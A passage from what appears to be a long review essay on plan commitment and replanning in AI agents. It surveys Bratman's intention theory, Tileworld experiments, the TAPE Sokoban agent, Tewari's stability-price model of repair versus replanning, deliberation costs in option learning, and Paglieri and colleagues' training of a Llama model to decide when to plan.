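The gap also rose to a peak and then fell. In a slow world, few new options turn up and the agent has time to consider them all, so filtering saves little. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options and less time for each, so filtering saves more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so losing a good opportunity to the filter does more damage. In the fastest world, both agents scored very poorly.

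Pollack presents her results as a replication of Kinny and Georgeff's, but the two experiments gave different results in fast-changing worlds. Cautious agents outperformed committed ones there in Kinny and Georgeff's experiment, but never did in Pollack's. A likely reason is that her agents had more to think about, so each reconsideration took longer. She also found that, past a certain point in either direction, more commitment brought no further improvement and less commitment did no further harm.

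Simari and Parsons compared agents built on Bratman's model with agents that did most of their computation in advance. Ideally, the second type has a table listing the best move in every possible state of the grid. An agent with such a table can reconsider at every step with almost no further computation. Sutton and colleagues proved that, in this situation, interrupting a course of action can only help.

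The table becomes too large to compute as the grid grows. The agent can be on any square, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so a grid of n by n squares has n² × 2^(n²) states. That is about a million for a 4 × 4 grid, 10¹⁶ for 7 × 7 and 10¹²³ for 20 × 20. Simari and Parsons therefore used approximations, such as an agent that considered only the three nearest holes. These did better than the agents with plans on the 7 × 7 grid but worse on the 20 × 20 grid. A plan seems most useful when the agent can't work out good answers in advance. The experiment is weaker evidence on how firmly to hold to a plan, because the agents with plans used an adaptive rule for deciding when to reconsider.

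### Missed opportunities and stale plans

A bold agent can miss a better option or continue with a plan that no longer serves its purpose. Bratman argues that an agent should drop a commitment when it can see, without working it out, that changing course would be worthwhile. He makes an exception for agents with a special reason to distrust their own judgement. That exception could cover many language models, since an option that looks obviously better in one sample may look worse in the next.

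Bratman is less strict about artificial agents. He suggests that a designer could build in whichever rule works best in the long run, even if it sometimes holds the agent to an obviously inferior plan. Safety researchers worried about agents pursuing expired subgoals would have reason to object to such a rule, even if it worked well on average.

The filter screens new options, but a plan can go stale without any new option appearing. When a colleague removes the slow query from the checkout page, for example, no more attractive option appears to trigger the override. Bratman, Israel and Pollack list monitoring existing plans as a problem their design does not solve. Hui and colleagues' tests suggest that this problem is serious for language models.

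Cariani proposes a more general trigger for the override. The agent would reconsider whenever an alternative was much better on at least one factor that the agent could check with little or no effort, with a separate threshold for each factor. A Tileworld agent might respond to a hole that was worth many more points or much closer. Cariani has not yet tested the idea in simulations, and it still relies on comparing options, so it could miss the removal of the query. A scaffold could cover that case by storing the reason for each subgoal, such as "the checkout page runs this query", and occasionally checking that it is still true. This would take much less work than writing a new plan.

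### A language-model agent that keeps to its plan

Otani and colleagues tested a simple version of this policy. Their agent revised its plan only when a tool call failed, and it performed as well as step-by-step planning at a lower cost.

*TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) enforces commitment much more strictly. It addresses tasks in which a single mistake can make success impossible, such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one pushed against the wrong wall may be stuck for good.

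Their agent works as follows:

1. The language model writes several complete plans, including the state that it expects after each action.
2. The scaffold merges matching states, which joins the plans into a graph. The agent can now combine the start of one plan with the end of another.
3. The model estimates the reward for reaching each state and the cost of each action. A conventional optimisation program then picks the best path that stays within the budget.
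4. The scaffold restricts the model's output so that it can produce only the next action on that path.
5. After each action, the scaffold compares the actual state with the expected one. If they match, the agent continues, and if they don't, it builds a new graph and chooses a new path.

The fourth step removes what Jeong and colleagues call sampling error, in which the model reasons its way to one action and then outputs another. They distinguish this from planning error, in which the intended action itself makes the goal unreachable. Let p be the chance of a planning error at each step, s the chance of a sampling error and b the chance that a sampling error ruins the task. If lucky slips that rescue a bad plan are left out, an agent that chooses afresh at each of T steps succeeds with a probability of at most

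[(1 − p)(1 − sb)]ᵀ.

With p at 2 per cent, s at 5 per cent, b at one half and 20 steps, the agent succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Removing the sampling errors raises this to 67 per cent. If the graph offers two different actions at every step, the chance that both are bad is 0.02², and the agent would in theory succeed 99 per cent of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the optimiser chooses a workable action whenever there is one.

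Jeong and colleagues measured both kinds of error in Sokoban, using GPT-4.1-mini. They compared TAPE with ReAct, which chooses one action at a time, and with an agent that wrote a plan at the start and kept it in the prompt.

| Agent | Planning errors | Sampling errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Plan written at the start | 47.7% | 4.7% | 17% |
| TAPE | 36.7% | 0.0% | 46% |

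Just including a plan in the prompt nearly halved the sampling errors, and forcing the model to follow one eliminated them. Planning errors fell by less than the theory might suggest. Two independent attempts with ReAct's error rate would both fail about 26 per cent of the time, well below the 36.7 per cent that TAPE recorded. One model wrote all the plans, so they probably shared many mistakes or often proposed the same action. Adding more plans didn't solve this, as performance was best with four and fell with eight, possibly because the model struggled to merge so many consistently.

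TAPE also did better than both alternatives on household tasks, questions that required several searches, and arithmetic. Across the harder versions of the four tests, it raised success rates by an average of 21 percentage points. TAPE still did better when the other agents could sample as many plans at each step as it did, so its advantage doesn't come only from having more attempts. However, all the tests had tight budgets or limits on actions, which make a stray action unusually damaging and so favour commitment.

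To see which parts of the design mattered, Jeong and colleagues removed them in turn.

| Version of TAPE | Sokoban tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 46% |
| Model chooses the path instead of the optimiser | 42% |
| Model sees the path but can depart from it | 36% |
| No replanning after a mismatch | 38% |
| None of the three parts | 11% |

Removing the agent's commitment hurt its performance about as much as removing its ability to replan. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the gaps between the complete version and those missing one part could be partly chance, but the drop to 11 per cent is far too large to be explained that way.

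TAPE's method would be hard to apply in full to ordinary software work. In Sokoban, the agent can specify every move in advance, but a coding agent can't write an exact edit to a file it hasn't read. It would need a partial plan of the kind Bratman describes, in which the scaffold fixes the strategy and the model chooses the commands.

The mismatch check is also only as good as the model's predictions. It would detect an unexpected result from an edit to the slow query, but it wouldn't detect that the query no longer mattered, because every edit could still turn out as predicted.

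## The case for charging each change of plan

An agent that sticks to its plan is easy for others to work with, but it misses improvements because it seldom looks for them. Another approach lets the agent reconsider as often as it likes but penalizes each change of plan. The agent then switches only when the gain outweighs the losses from switching, including those to anyone who relies on the old plan.

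Suppose the agent in the checkout example has told two colleagues that it is building a cache, and each has spent three hours on work that depends on it. The agent then discovers that rewriting the query instead would save it two hours. If it counts only its own time, it switches, its colleagues lose six hours, and the team is four hours worse off. If it also has to count their six hours, it keeps building the cache, though it would still switch if the rewrite saved it seven hours.

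Sutton and colleagues' interruption theorem holds only if the agent counts every penalty for switching. Charging the agent for each change of plan makes it count a penalty that would otherwise fall on someone else.

### Reasons for keeping an old plan

Saving computation is not always a reason to keep a plan. Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that, in the worst case, reusing an old plan takes as much computation as planning from scratch, and that trying to keep as many of the old steps as possible can take more. For some problems, a computer can quickly find a working plan, but deciding whether a new plan could keep a given number of old steps is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. This holds even when the old and new goals differ in a single condition. Keeping the most old steps is harder because the planner can't stop at the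 first working plan it finds, but must also rule out every plan that would keep more.

Nebel and Koehler concluded that keeping as much of the old plan as possible makes sense only "if costs are charged for not executing already planned steps". Such costs arise when someone else has seen the plan and acted on it. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) argued that people who watch an agent, and other agents that cooperate with it, rely on its plans being predictable. The paper compared replanning with a program that repaired the old plan. On one delivery benchmark, according to Tewari, repair changed 8.9 per cent of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0 per cent. Repair could also be quicker. This doesn't contradict Nebel and Koehler's results, which concern the worst case.

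According to Tewari's summary, Cushing and Kambhampati (2005) argue in *Replanning: A New Perspective* that the usual reasons for preserving a plan all stem from the presence of other agents. Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues illustrate the idea in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* with a traveller flying from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas. A friend there has arranged to meet the traveller at the airport, and then a cheaper fare appears. The traveller is committed to the meeting, so they could change flights as long as the new plan still included it.

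In the same example, the traveller may also have paid a fare that the airline won't refund, and may have a deadline for reaching Los Angeles. Neither requires any loyalty to the old plan, because a traveller who planned afresh, already holding the ticket and knowing the deadline, would take both into account. But a traveller who considers only their own time and money will leave out the friend's wasted trip.

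### Repair, replan or give up

In November 2026, Tewari turned these arguments into a formal model. Tewari ran no experiments with agents, and the paper's 1.6 million numerical checks of the basic model test only whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Tewari compares the model only in general terms with the results of Fox and colleagues and with Yuan and colleagues' 2026 comparison of travel-planning agents, without fitting any numbers to them. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses possible investments whose value the paper's themes could affect.

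The model starts when something breaks part of a plan. The agent can repair the plan, replace it or give up the goal, and the three options are worth:

- Repair: V − Δ − c_R − σD_R
- Replan: V − c_P − σD_P
- Give up: W

V is the value of completing the best plan now available, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is. c_R and c_P are the costs of producing the repair and the new plan, and D_R and D_P are the numbers of actions each changes. σ is the price per changed action, which Tewari calls the "stability price". W is what the agent gets by giving up, for instance by handing the task to a person. Like Fox and colleagues, Tewari counts both removed and added actions, so replacing one step counts as two changes.

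As damage to a plan gets heavier, repair takes more effort, changes more actions and produces a worse plan, while the value of replanning stays the same. The agent should therefore repair the plan when the damage is below some threshold and replan when it is above. If a new plan is worth less than W, the value of giving up, the agent should repair light damage and give up when the damage is heavy.

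Tewari's baseline, chosen for illustration, is a plan with 30 actions left that is worth 40 if completed. A new plan costs 3 to produce and changes 24 actions. When half of the old plan is damaged, a repair costs about 2.61, gives a plan 2.83 worse than the best one and changes 3.75 actions on average. If changes are free, replanning is worth 37 and repair 34.56, so the agent should replan. But replanning also changes 20.25 more actions, and a high enough price on those changes cancels its lead. The two options are equal when

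σ = (Δ + c_R − c_P) / (D_P − D_R) = (2.83 + 2.61 − 3) / (24 − 3.75) ≈ 0.12.

If the charge is any higher, the agent should keep the repaired plan even though a new one would be better for the task. The same formulas give the threshold for other charges.

| Price per changed action | Repair beats replanning when damage is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 0.12 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.67 or more | 100% |

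The last row shows what Tewari calls "stability lock-in", where the penalty for replanning is so high that the agent patches a completely ruined plan instead of writing a new one.

A high price can also make the agent give up. Suppose handing the task to a person is worth 30. Once the price exceeds about 0.29, replanning is worth less than that. At a price of 0.4, the agent should still repair a half-damaged plan, because the repaired plan is worth 33.1. If three-quarters of the plan is damaged, the repaired plan is worth only 28.3, so the agent should hand the task over. Handing it over may be sensible if a person is available and the change would burden everyone else as much as the price implies. If the designer has set the price too high, the agent will hand over work it could have finished.

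### How damage spreads through a plan

In these calculations, damage means the share of the remaining actions that the agent must recheck. It is usually larger than the share that broke, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

When each step of a ten-step plan needs the result of the one before, a break in one step casts doubt on that step and every step after it. If every step is equally likely to break, a single break casts doubt on an average of (10 + 9 + … + 1)/10 = 5.5 steps. If the agent can split the same work into two independent chains of five, the average falls to (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/5 = 3.

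Tewari gives a formula for any plan in which a single randomly chosen step breaks:

average number of steps affected = 1 + R/n

Here n is the number of steps and R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. The single chain has 45 such pairs, so the average is 1 + 45/10 = 5.5. The two chains have a total of 20 such pairs, so the average is 1 + 20/10 = 3.

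This can change whether the agent should replan. When changes are free, the baseline threshold is 32 per cent. In the single chain, a break in any of the first seven steps puts at least four of the ten steps in doubt, so seven breaks in ten lead to a new plan. In the two chains, only a break in the first two steps of either chain puts that many in doubt, so four breaks in ten lead to a new plan. An agent can therefore keep more of its plans by arranging independent work in parallel.

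These are worst-case figures. If the agent can replace a broken step with one that has the same effect, the later steps don't need to change. When a caching library is withdrawn, for example, the agent might install another that accepts the same commands. A scaffold would also need a record of which steps depend on which, and an ordinary to-do list doesn't include one.

### Why a worse plan can be worth keeping

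In the cases so far, the plan has broken and the agent has had to respond. More often, the plan still works but has become somewhat worse than the alternatives. Tewari covers this case by letting disruptions accumulate over time. In each period, the agent either keeps the plan and takes a penalty for its flaws, or takes a penalty for repairing or replacing it.

If changing the plan causes a fixed loss, the agent should tolerate small flaws. Suppose two rounds of work remain, a revision causes a loss of 6, and the flaws cause a loss of f in each round. Revising now saves 2f, so it is worthwhile only if f is more than 3. Now suppose there is an even chance that a new disruption will damage the plan before the second round, whether or not the agent has revised it. The revision then saves f in the first round but only half as much on average in the second. That makes 1.5f in total, so f has to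 be more than 4. In this example, the agent should tolerate larger flaws when a new disruption is more likely. Tewari found the same pattern in 22 of 25 numerical versions of the longer model, with no change in two and a slight reversal in one.

The result is a switching margin. The agent keeps a plan it would not choose if it were starting again, because the improvement is too small to justify the change. Howard's margin guards against small errors of judgement, but in Tewari's model the agent makes no errors and a margin is still the best policy. An agent that both makes errors and disrupts others has two reasons for a margin, and the right size for the margin depends on both.

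The effect also depends on whether the charge is fixed or rises with the size of the change. Suppose a manager has to approve every revised plan, and this takes an hour however much has changed. A fixed charge for that hour gives the agent a reason to leave the plan alone, but it doesn't favour a repair over a new plan, because both take the same hour to approve. The charge favours repair only if it rises with the number of changes, as it would if it reflected the time the manager spends reading each one.

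Each repair fits new steps around old ones, so the plan becomes harder to follow, a problem Tewari calls "patch debt". Suppose a repair takes 1 unit of work, a new plan takes 6, and every patch in the plan adds 0.2 units to each later step. With ten steps left, a first patch adds up to 1 + 2 = 3 units, so the agent should repair. If the plan already contains one patch, the total for another repair is 1 + 4 = 5, still less than a new plan. If it contains two, the total is 7, and the agent should make a new plan. In the checkout example, the agent might add a step to clear the cache when prices change and another for discounts, then redesign the whole thing when someone asks it to support a second currency.

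Tewari acknowledges that patch debt is an assumption. A repair that tidies the plan could reduce the debt, and if the debt stops growing while it is still small, the agent may do best to keep patching indefinitely.

The model can also be used to calculate the value of knowing how bad the damage is. In the baseline with free changes, suppose a disruption is equally likely to have damaged 10 per cent of the plan or 50 per cent. Without checking, the agent should replan, for a value of 37. If it checks first, it can repair light damage, for a value of 39.4, and replan after heavy damage, for an average of 38.2. It should check if doing so reduces the value by less than about 1.2. If the damage were always heavy, the agent should replan every time without checking. Letting an agent reconsider freely therefore makes sense only if each review reduces the value by less than the information is expected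 to add.

### When a new plan costs almost nothing

Language models make new plans much easier to produce. In the model, this leads to constant replanning unless changes carry a penalty. If the effort of making a new plan in the baseline falls from 3 to 0.3 and changes carry no penalty, the threshold for replanning drops from 32 per cent damage to about 6 per cent. As the effort approaches zero, so does the threshold, and the agent throws away its plan at almost every disturbance.

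A charge for changing plans can prevent this, but it has to be higher when new plans are free. Keeping the repaired plan at half damage then requires a charge of at least (2.83 + 2.61)/20.25, or about 0.27, instead of 0.12. Tewari concludes that an agent with free replanning should keep an old plan only for the sake of those who rely on it, and recommends that designers start charging agents for changes before planning gets any cheaper.

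This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that even a slight repair carries a penalty and leaves the plan slightly worse. Tewari notes that if small repairs carried no penalty and were just as good, the agent would keep making them. Small repairs often take a language model very little compute, since changing one line of a to-do list takes fewer tokens than writing a new list.

A more serious difficulty is that, in the basic model, successful replanning always finds the best plan. A language model produces one sample, which may be worse than the plan it replaces. In an appendix, Tewari allows replanning to fail. Suppose the planning cost is zero, but one new plan in ten fails and leaves the agent with an outcome worth 20 instead of 40. The average loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which has the same effect on the decision as a planning cost of 2. If repairs always succeed, the agent should repair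 the old plan when the damage is no more than about 24 per cent, even though the planning cost is zero and nobody else depends on that plan.

An agent working alone can therefore have a good reason to keep its plan. Having plenty of computation doesn't remove that reason, though more reliable planning would. A designer who penalizes such an agent for changing plans is in effect penalizing it for its mistakes, and should set the penalty according to how often its new plans turn out worse than the old ones.

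### Where the price comes from

Tewari describes the stability price as a "policy knob", a number the designer sets to reflect how much changes burden other people and agents. Most of the other quantities in the model are easier to measure. A scaffold can log the tokens and time each repair and each new plan takes, and it can count changed actions. To learn how much worse repaired plans are, it would occasionally have to produce both a repair and a new plan for the same disruption and compare them. But the agent's own logs don't show how much a change burdened a colleague.

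Even if the total penalty is right, penalizing every changed action equally can mislead the agent. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) compared three ways of replanning in a simulated warehouse with forklifts, transports and tow-trucks, where packages fell off and vehicles broke down. The planner looked for any plan that worked, the plan that kept the most old actions, or the plan that broke the fewest commitments between agents, such as delivering a package to the worker who packs it. Across 48 problems of increasing size, the plans that kept the most actions generally broke the most commitments. They also took far longer to find than plans made from scratch, in line with Nebel and Koehler's results.

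The finding is plausible because, even if the planner changes only a few actions, those may be the ones others were counting on. An action it keeps may also no longer have the effect others need, because the situation has changed.

*Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) gives an example with two delivery agents. The first plans to drive a van to a city, and the second plans to use the van from there to reach a village that trucks can't get to. Then the first agent's driver becomes unavailable, and the van turns out to be in a nearby village. A new driver could take a truck that is already at the starting point. By Fox and colleagues' measure, this changes 10 actions, but it leaves the second agent without a van and delays it by 368 units of time. If the new driver fetches the van first instead, 14 actions change and the second agent is unaffected. A fixed penalty per changed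 action would push the first agent towards the truck.

Babli and colleagues built a planner that tries to keep using the old plan's vehicles, tools and other objects, even if the actions change. They compared it with replanning and with a repair program that keeps similar actions, on 20 randomly generated delivery problems.

| How the agents fixed their plans | Second agent's plan failed | Second agent's average delay | First agent's average delay |
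|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | 17 of 20 | 415.6 | 34.7 |
| Keeping similar actions | 16 of 20 | 745.8 | 53.5 |
| Keeping the same objects | 7 of 20 | 94.5 | 134.4 |

Keeping the same objects took the first agent about 81 more units of time than keeping similar actions, but saved the second agent about 651. In 20 problems about robots sharing keys and batteries, it prevented every failure of the second agent's plan. In 20 problems about Mars rovers, it prevented no more failures than the other methods, but the delays were shorter.

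We can't infer much about ordinary work from the size of these effects, because Babli and colleagues designed the problems so that one agent's changes could disrupt the other. Each method also used a different planning program. Both agents used the same method in each trial, so the long delay in the second row is probably partly due to how the second agent repaired its own plan. It had to revise its plan about as often as under replanning, but lost much more time. The van example doesn't depend on these results, and it is enough to show that a plan that changes fewer actions than another can do more harm.

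The measure also ignores the order of the steps, as Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues point out in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, so swapping two of them counts as no change. An agent that kept switching between measuring the page first and reading the database schema first would incur no penalty, although this is a clear case of plan churn. Howard's edit distance would count each swap.

An alternative is to penalize broken commitments directly. Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues treat each commitment as an optional goal with its own penalty. The planner can break a commitment if keeping it would be worse, and it has no reason to preserve steps that nobody relies on. The traveller would be penalized for missing the friend in Las Vegas but not for changing flights. In the checkout example, the scaffold could record that two colleagues need a cache by Friday and penalize the agent only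 if a new plan leaves them without one.

Someone still has to choose the penalties, and a poor choice can do real damage. In their experiments on keeping old actions, Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues gave the planner 500 points for each goal achieved and took away 1,000 for each goal missed and each old action dropped. Leaving aside action costs, missing a goal made a plan's score 1,500 points lower, while dropping two old actions made it 2,000 lower, so the planner would miss a goal to avoid dropping two actions. The researchers were still studying how the values affected the plans.

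When agents work with people, the most practical way to set the penalty for changing a plan may be to use those people's reports. A colleague who has to redo three hours of work can report it, and the team could adjust the penalty for breaking that kind of promise. This would be slow and would miss harm that nobody reports, but it would base the penalty on the actual effects of changing plans.

If an agent notices that a subgoal has lost its purpose, a modest charge should not keep it working on that subgoal. In the baseline, when the current plan has become worthless, replanning is better at any charge below about 1.5 per changed action, more than twice the charge at which the agent would always repair a broken plan. But Tewari's basic model begins with a disruption that stops at least one action from working, and the removal of the slow query may not stop any. The version with repeated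 disruptions lets a plan lose value while its steps still work, but in that version the agent always knows how much value the plan has lost.

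## The case for teaching agents when to replan

An agent can't tell how much value its plan has lost without thinking about it, and thinking takes time and computation. A fixed schedule makes it think too often in some situations and too rarely in others, so some researchers instead have the agent decide each time whether to think again, either by estimating what the thinking is worth or by relying on a habit learned in training.

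### Thinking as an action

*Principles of Metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) treats thinking as one of the actions an agent can take. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) explains that, under Russell and Wefald's method, the agent always has a default action, such as the next step of its plan. It can take that action now, or think first and perhaps find a better one.

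value of thinking = expected value of the action chosen after thinking − value of the default action − cost of the time spent thinking

The agent thinks for as long as this value is positive, and then acts.

In the checkout example, suppose the cache is worth 10. The agent believes there is an 80 per cent chance that rewriting the query is worth 5 and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth 14, so the cache looks better on average. If the agent thought further and learned the true value, it would gain 4 by switching in the 20 per cent case and nothing otherwise, so the thinking is worth 0.8 before accounting for the resources it uses. If the rewrite could never be worth more than 9, thinking about it would be worth nothing, however unsure the agent was of the exact figure.

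*Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) uses a simpler standard, under which an agent is optimal if it deliberates exactly when doing so will change its intentions. This ignores the size of the improvement. Bratman and colleagues' robot Rosie would meet the standard by stopping to discover that repairing a tube is slightly better than replacing it, even if the decision used more resources than it saved.

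Both standards depend on something the agent can't know until it has done the thinking. It can estimate the answer, but the estimate also takes computation, and the agent could then ask whether the estimate was worth making. Russell and Wefald limit this regress with two simplifications. The agent considers one piece of thinking at a time, and it values each as if it had to act immediately afterwards. This can undervalue thoughts that are useful only in combination. For example, working out either how long the rewrite would take or how much time it would save might not change the agent's choice, but working out both could.

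An agent can also watch for a sign of trouble that takes little computation to check. In a simulation by Parsons and colleagues, a robot collects potato crisps from two rooms in a food factory. Ten times a second, its navigation system rates how well the current route suits the situation, and a sharp fall in the rating makes the robot reconsider where to go. When the robot found the door to room A closed, the only other route ran through a cluttered corridor and the rating fell to 0.2, so it went to room B first. When it came back, the door was still closed and the rating fell again, but this time the robot had no alternative, so reconsidering changed nothing. The robot could use the rating to detect a problem, but not to tell whether reconsidering would help.

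### Calculating when to reconsider

Schut and Wooldridge built an agent that estimates the value of reconsidering, and tested it in a Tileworld where agents score by walking to holes. The agent knows how often new holes appear, but not where. It reconsiders its target when

distance to target > average distance to a square on the grid ÷ number of new holes expected since it last reconsidered.

The right-hand side is a rough guess at the distance to the nearest new hole. Suppose the average distance is 12 squares and the target is 5 squares away. If the agent expects two new holes, the guess is 6 and it keeps walking. If it expects three, the guess is 4 and it reconsiders.

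Schut and Wooldridge compared this agent with the bold and cautious types that Kinny and Georgeff had tested. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did best at every rate of change. When making a plan took as long as four moves, the adaptive agent scored about the same as the bold agent with far fewer moves, and the cautious agent did worst.

Language-model agents are closer to the second case, because they plan slowly. A weakness of the rule is that it ignores planning time, although the theory behind it takes that time into account. As planning got slower, the agent became less committed to its plans, because more of the world changed while it was planning. Counting planning time as a drawback of replanning would have pushed the agent toward keeping its plans.

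The researchers also told the agent how fast its world changed, and that rate stayed constant. Nobody can tell a coding agent how often its colleagues will remove a query from the page it is working on. It would have to learn that rate from experience, and it might do better to learn directly when to reconsider.

### Penalizing switches during training

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. It can learn whole courses of action, which Sutton and colleagues call options, and when to end each one. Without some restraint, however, it may learn to end them all immediately. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained such programs on Atari video games, and the options soon lasted only a single step.

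Sutton and colleagues' interruption theorem helps explain this. If the agent always chooses the best option, the value of continuing with option o in situation s, Q(s, o), can equal the value of choosing afresh, V(s), but never exceed it. The agent therefore gains no extra reward by continuing, and any error that makes the current option look slightly worse gives it a reason to stop.

Harb and colleagues therefore subtracted a "deliberation cost", η, from the reward whenever an option ended. Training then makes an option less likely to end in situation s if

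Q(s, o) − V(s) + η > 0.

During training, the agent learns to keep its current option unless choosing again is better by more than η, so a scaffold doesn't have to apply this switching margin. The penalty per step is also a tenth as large for an option that lasts ten steps as for one that ends after one step.

| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
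| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A deliberation cost of 0.02 gave the highest score in all four games. In Amidar, where the player moves around a grid of paths, the options ended mostly at intersections, where the player has a choice to make. Luck may partly explain why 0.02 did best in every game, though. A second version, which also counted the deliberation costs expected later in the game, gave erratic results. In Hero, it scored 0 with a cost of 0.005 and 19,745 with a cost of 0.03.

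A fixed penalty for ending an option is also hard to set, because the same number matters less in a game with larger rewards. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) let the penalty vary with the agent's own estimates. It equals the value of the current option minus the value of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. If continuing is worth 10 and the best alternative 7, the penalty is 3, and it falls to zero if the alternative improves to 10. The researchers had to train the agent separately to match this figure, because an agent that chose its own penalty to maximise reward would choose zero.

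They tested the method in a game where the agent steers a ball past obstacles to a target, and moved the target after 250 rounds. In the next ten rounds, the agent with the varying cost reached the target 52 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent with a fixed cost. Results differed widely between the ten training runs. Over the next 250 rounds, the agent with the varying cost also did better, reaching the target 97 per cent of the time, against 88 per cent with a fixed cost.

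Long commitments are not valuable in themselves. A third method reduced the penalty the longer an option lasted. In a simple maze of four rooms, its options lasted 27 steps on average, but the agent took 69 steps to reach its goal. With Ammoura and colleagues' penalty, the agent held its options for about 3 steps and reached the goal in 19.

A penalty based on the gap between two options does little to prevent oscillation, because it falls to zero when the options are equally good, which is when an agent is most likely to flip between them. A fixed margin would still discourage switching.

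### The costs and benefits of a new plan

In *Learning When to Plan*, which they revised in February 2026, Paglieri and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models. The benefit of replanning is the reward the agent can expect with a new plan minus the reward it can expect with the old one, averaged over the new plans it might write. Against this they set three costs:

cost of planning = tokens + delay + instability.

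Longer plans use more tokens. Delay matters when the environment changes while the model is writing. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a controller for robots and similar agents. At each opportunity, the controller decides whether to call the planner, how much text to send it and how long to allow. Such limits become more important over a long task, because the prompt grows and planning slows down. Paglieri and colleagues used games that wait for the player, so delay did not put their agents at a disadvantage.

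Instability is the harm done when an agent keeps changing course, for example by retracing its steps or switching between subgoals. They express it as

instability cost = k × planning frequency × (1 − average plan quality),

where k sets the scale. An agent that plans at every step with an average quality of 0.8 has an instability cost of 0.2k. It could cut this to 0.05k either by planning every fourth step or by raising its plan quality to 0.95. The formula is only a way of thinking about the problem, and the researchers never calculate it for their agents.

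The benefit of a new plan tends to grow as the old one ages, so an intermediate replanning frequency is usually best. Suppose an agent loses 8 points each time it makes a plan, and at each step loses points equal to the age of its plan in steps. If it replans at every step, its plan is always fresh, but it loses 8 points per step to planning. If it replans every fourth step, it loses an average of 2 points per step to planning and 1.5 to ageing, a total of 3.5. If it replans every 16th step, it loses 0.5 to planning and 7.5 to ageing, which is 8 again.

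If plans aged 16 times more slowly, the best interval would be 16 steps instead of 4. An agent whose surroundings are sometimes busy and sometimes calm would need both intervals in the same task, which a fixed schedule can't provide.

Some evidence from language models also supports teaching agents when to replan. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that made long plans based on guesses about what they couldn't see with agents whose plans covered only what they had seen. The two kinds of agent had similar accuracy across three models. The long plans failed more often, and replanning after those failures was efficient only when the agent had useful information to base its guesses on.

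### How often should an untrained model plan?

Paglieri and colleagues first measured how planning frequency affected Llama 3.3 70B without any extra training. They used Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Each agent played in 100 randomly generated worlds.

| Planning frequency | Score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
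| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

The agent that planned every four steps did best, and Paglieri and colleagues call this a "Goldilocks" frequency. Planning at every step scored 0.006 higher than never planning, a gap that could easily be chance, and used 69 times as many tokens. The four-step agent's lead is larger, but the researchers tried several intervals, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.

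Extra computation could account for some of the benefit of frequent planning in Zhang and colleagues' block-pushing test, but it can't explain a decline in performance as easily. The Crafter agent that planned at every step generated more than three times as many tokens as the four-step agent and still scored lower.

The second test was a search through a network of points. The agent could see only the connections near its current position and had to find its way to a target point. The researchers counted a backtrack whenever it returned to the point it had occupied two steps earlier, as in the path A, B, A. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most and reached the target less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that it kept changing its plan.

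Backtracking is an imperfect sign of excessive replanning. Turning back from a dead end counts as backtracking even though the agent has no choice, while circling from A to B to C and back to A doesn't count. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, so frequent planning can't be the only cause. Both these agents and those that planned often probably failed to commit to a course of action, since an agent with no plan also chooses afresh at every step.

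The scaffold may have contributed to the problem. It removed the previous plan from the prompt whenever the model wrote a new one, so a model about to return to an old strategy had no record of the plan that first used it. Better records of earlier plans might therefore make frequent planning less harmful.

Results for other models were less clear. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did much worse in Crafter as it planned more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did badly there when it planned at every step, but this was partly a formatting problem rather than indecision, because it confused the scaffold's plan markers with the ones it had learned to use for its own reasoning. In the network search, Gemini did best when it never planned or planned about once, at the start. The researchers suggest that the task was too easy for it to need plans.

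### Training a model to choose

When Paglieri and colleagues simply told models to plan only when necessary, the models often planned at every step or never. The researchers therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages to time its planning better.

First, they had the 70B model play 1,024 games of Crafter, making a new plan every 2 to 12 steps. The small model learned to imitate these games, which included many examples of both planning and acting without a new plan. It then played Crafter itself, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for its score. At each turn it could write a new plan before acting or just act. For comparison, the researchers trained versions that never planned and versions that skipped the imitation stage.

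| Training of the 8B model | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 (992 tokens) | 0.343 (1,870 tokens) |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 (505 tokens) | 0.210 (10,819 tokens) |
| Both | 0.298 (878 tokens) | 0.387 (1,714 tokens) |

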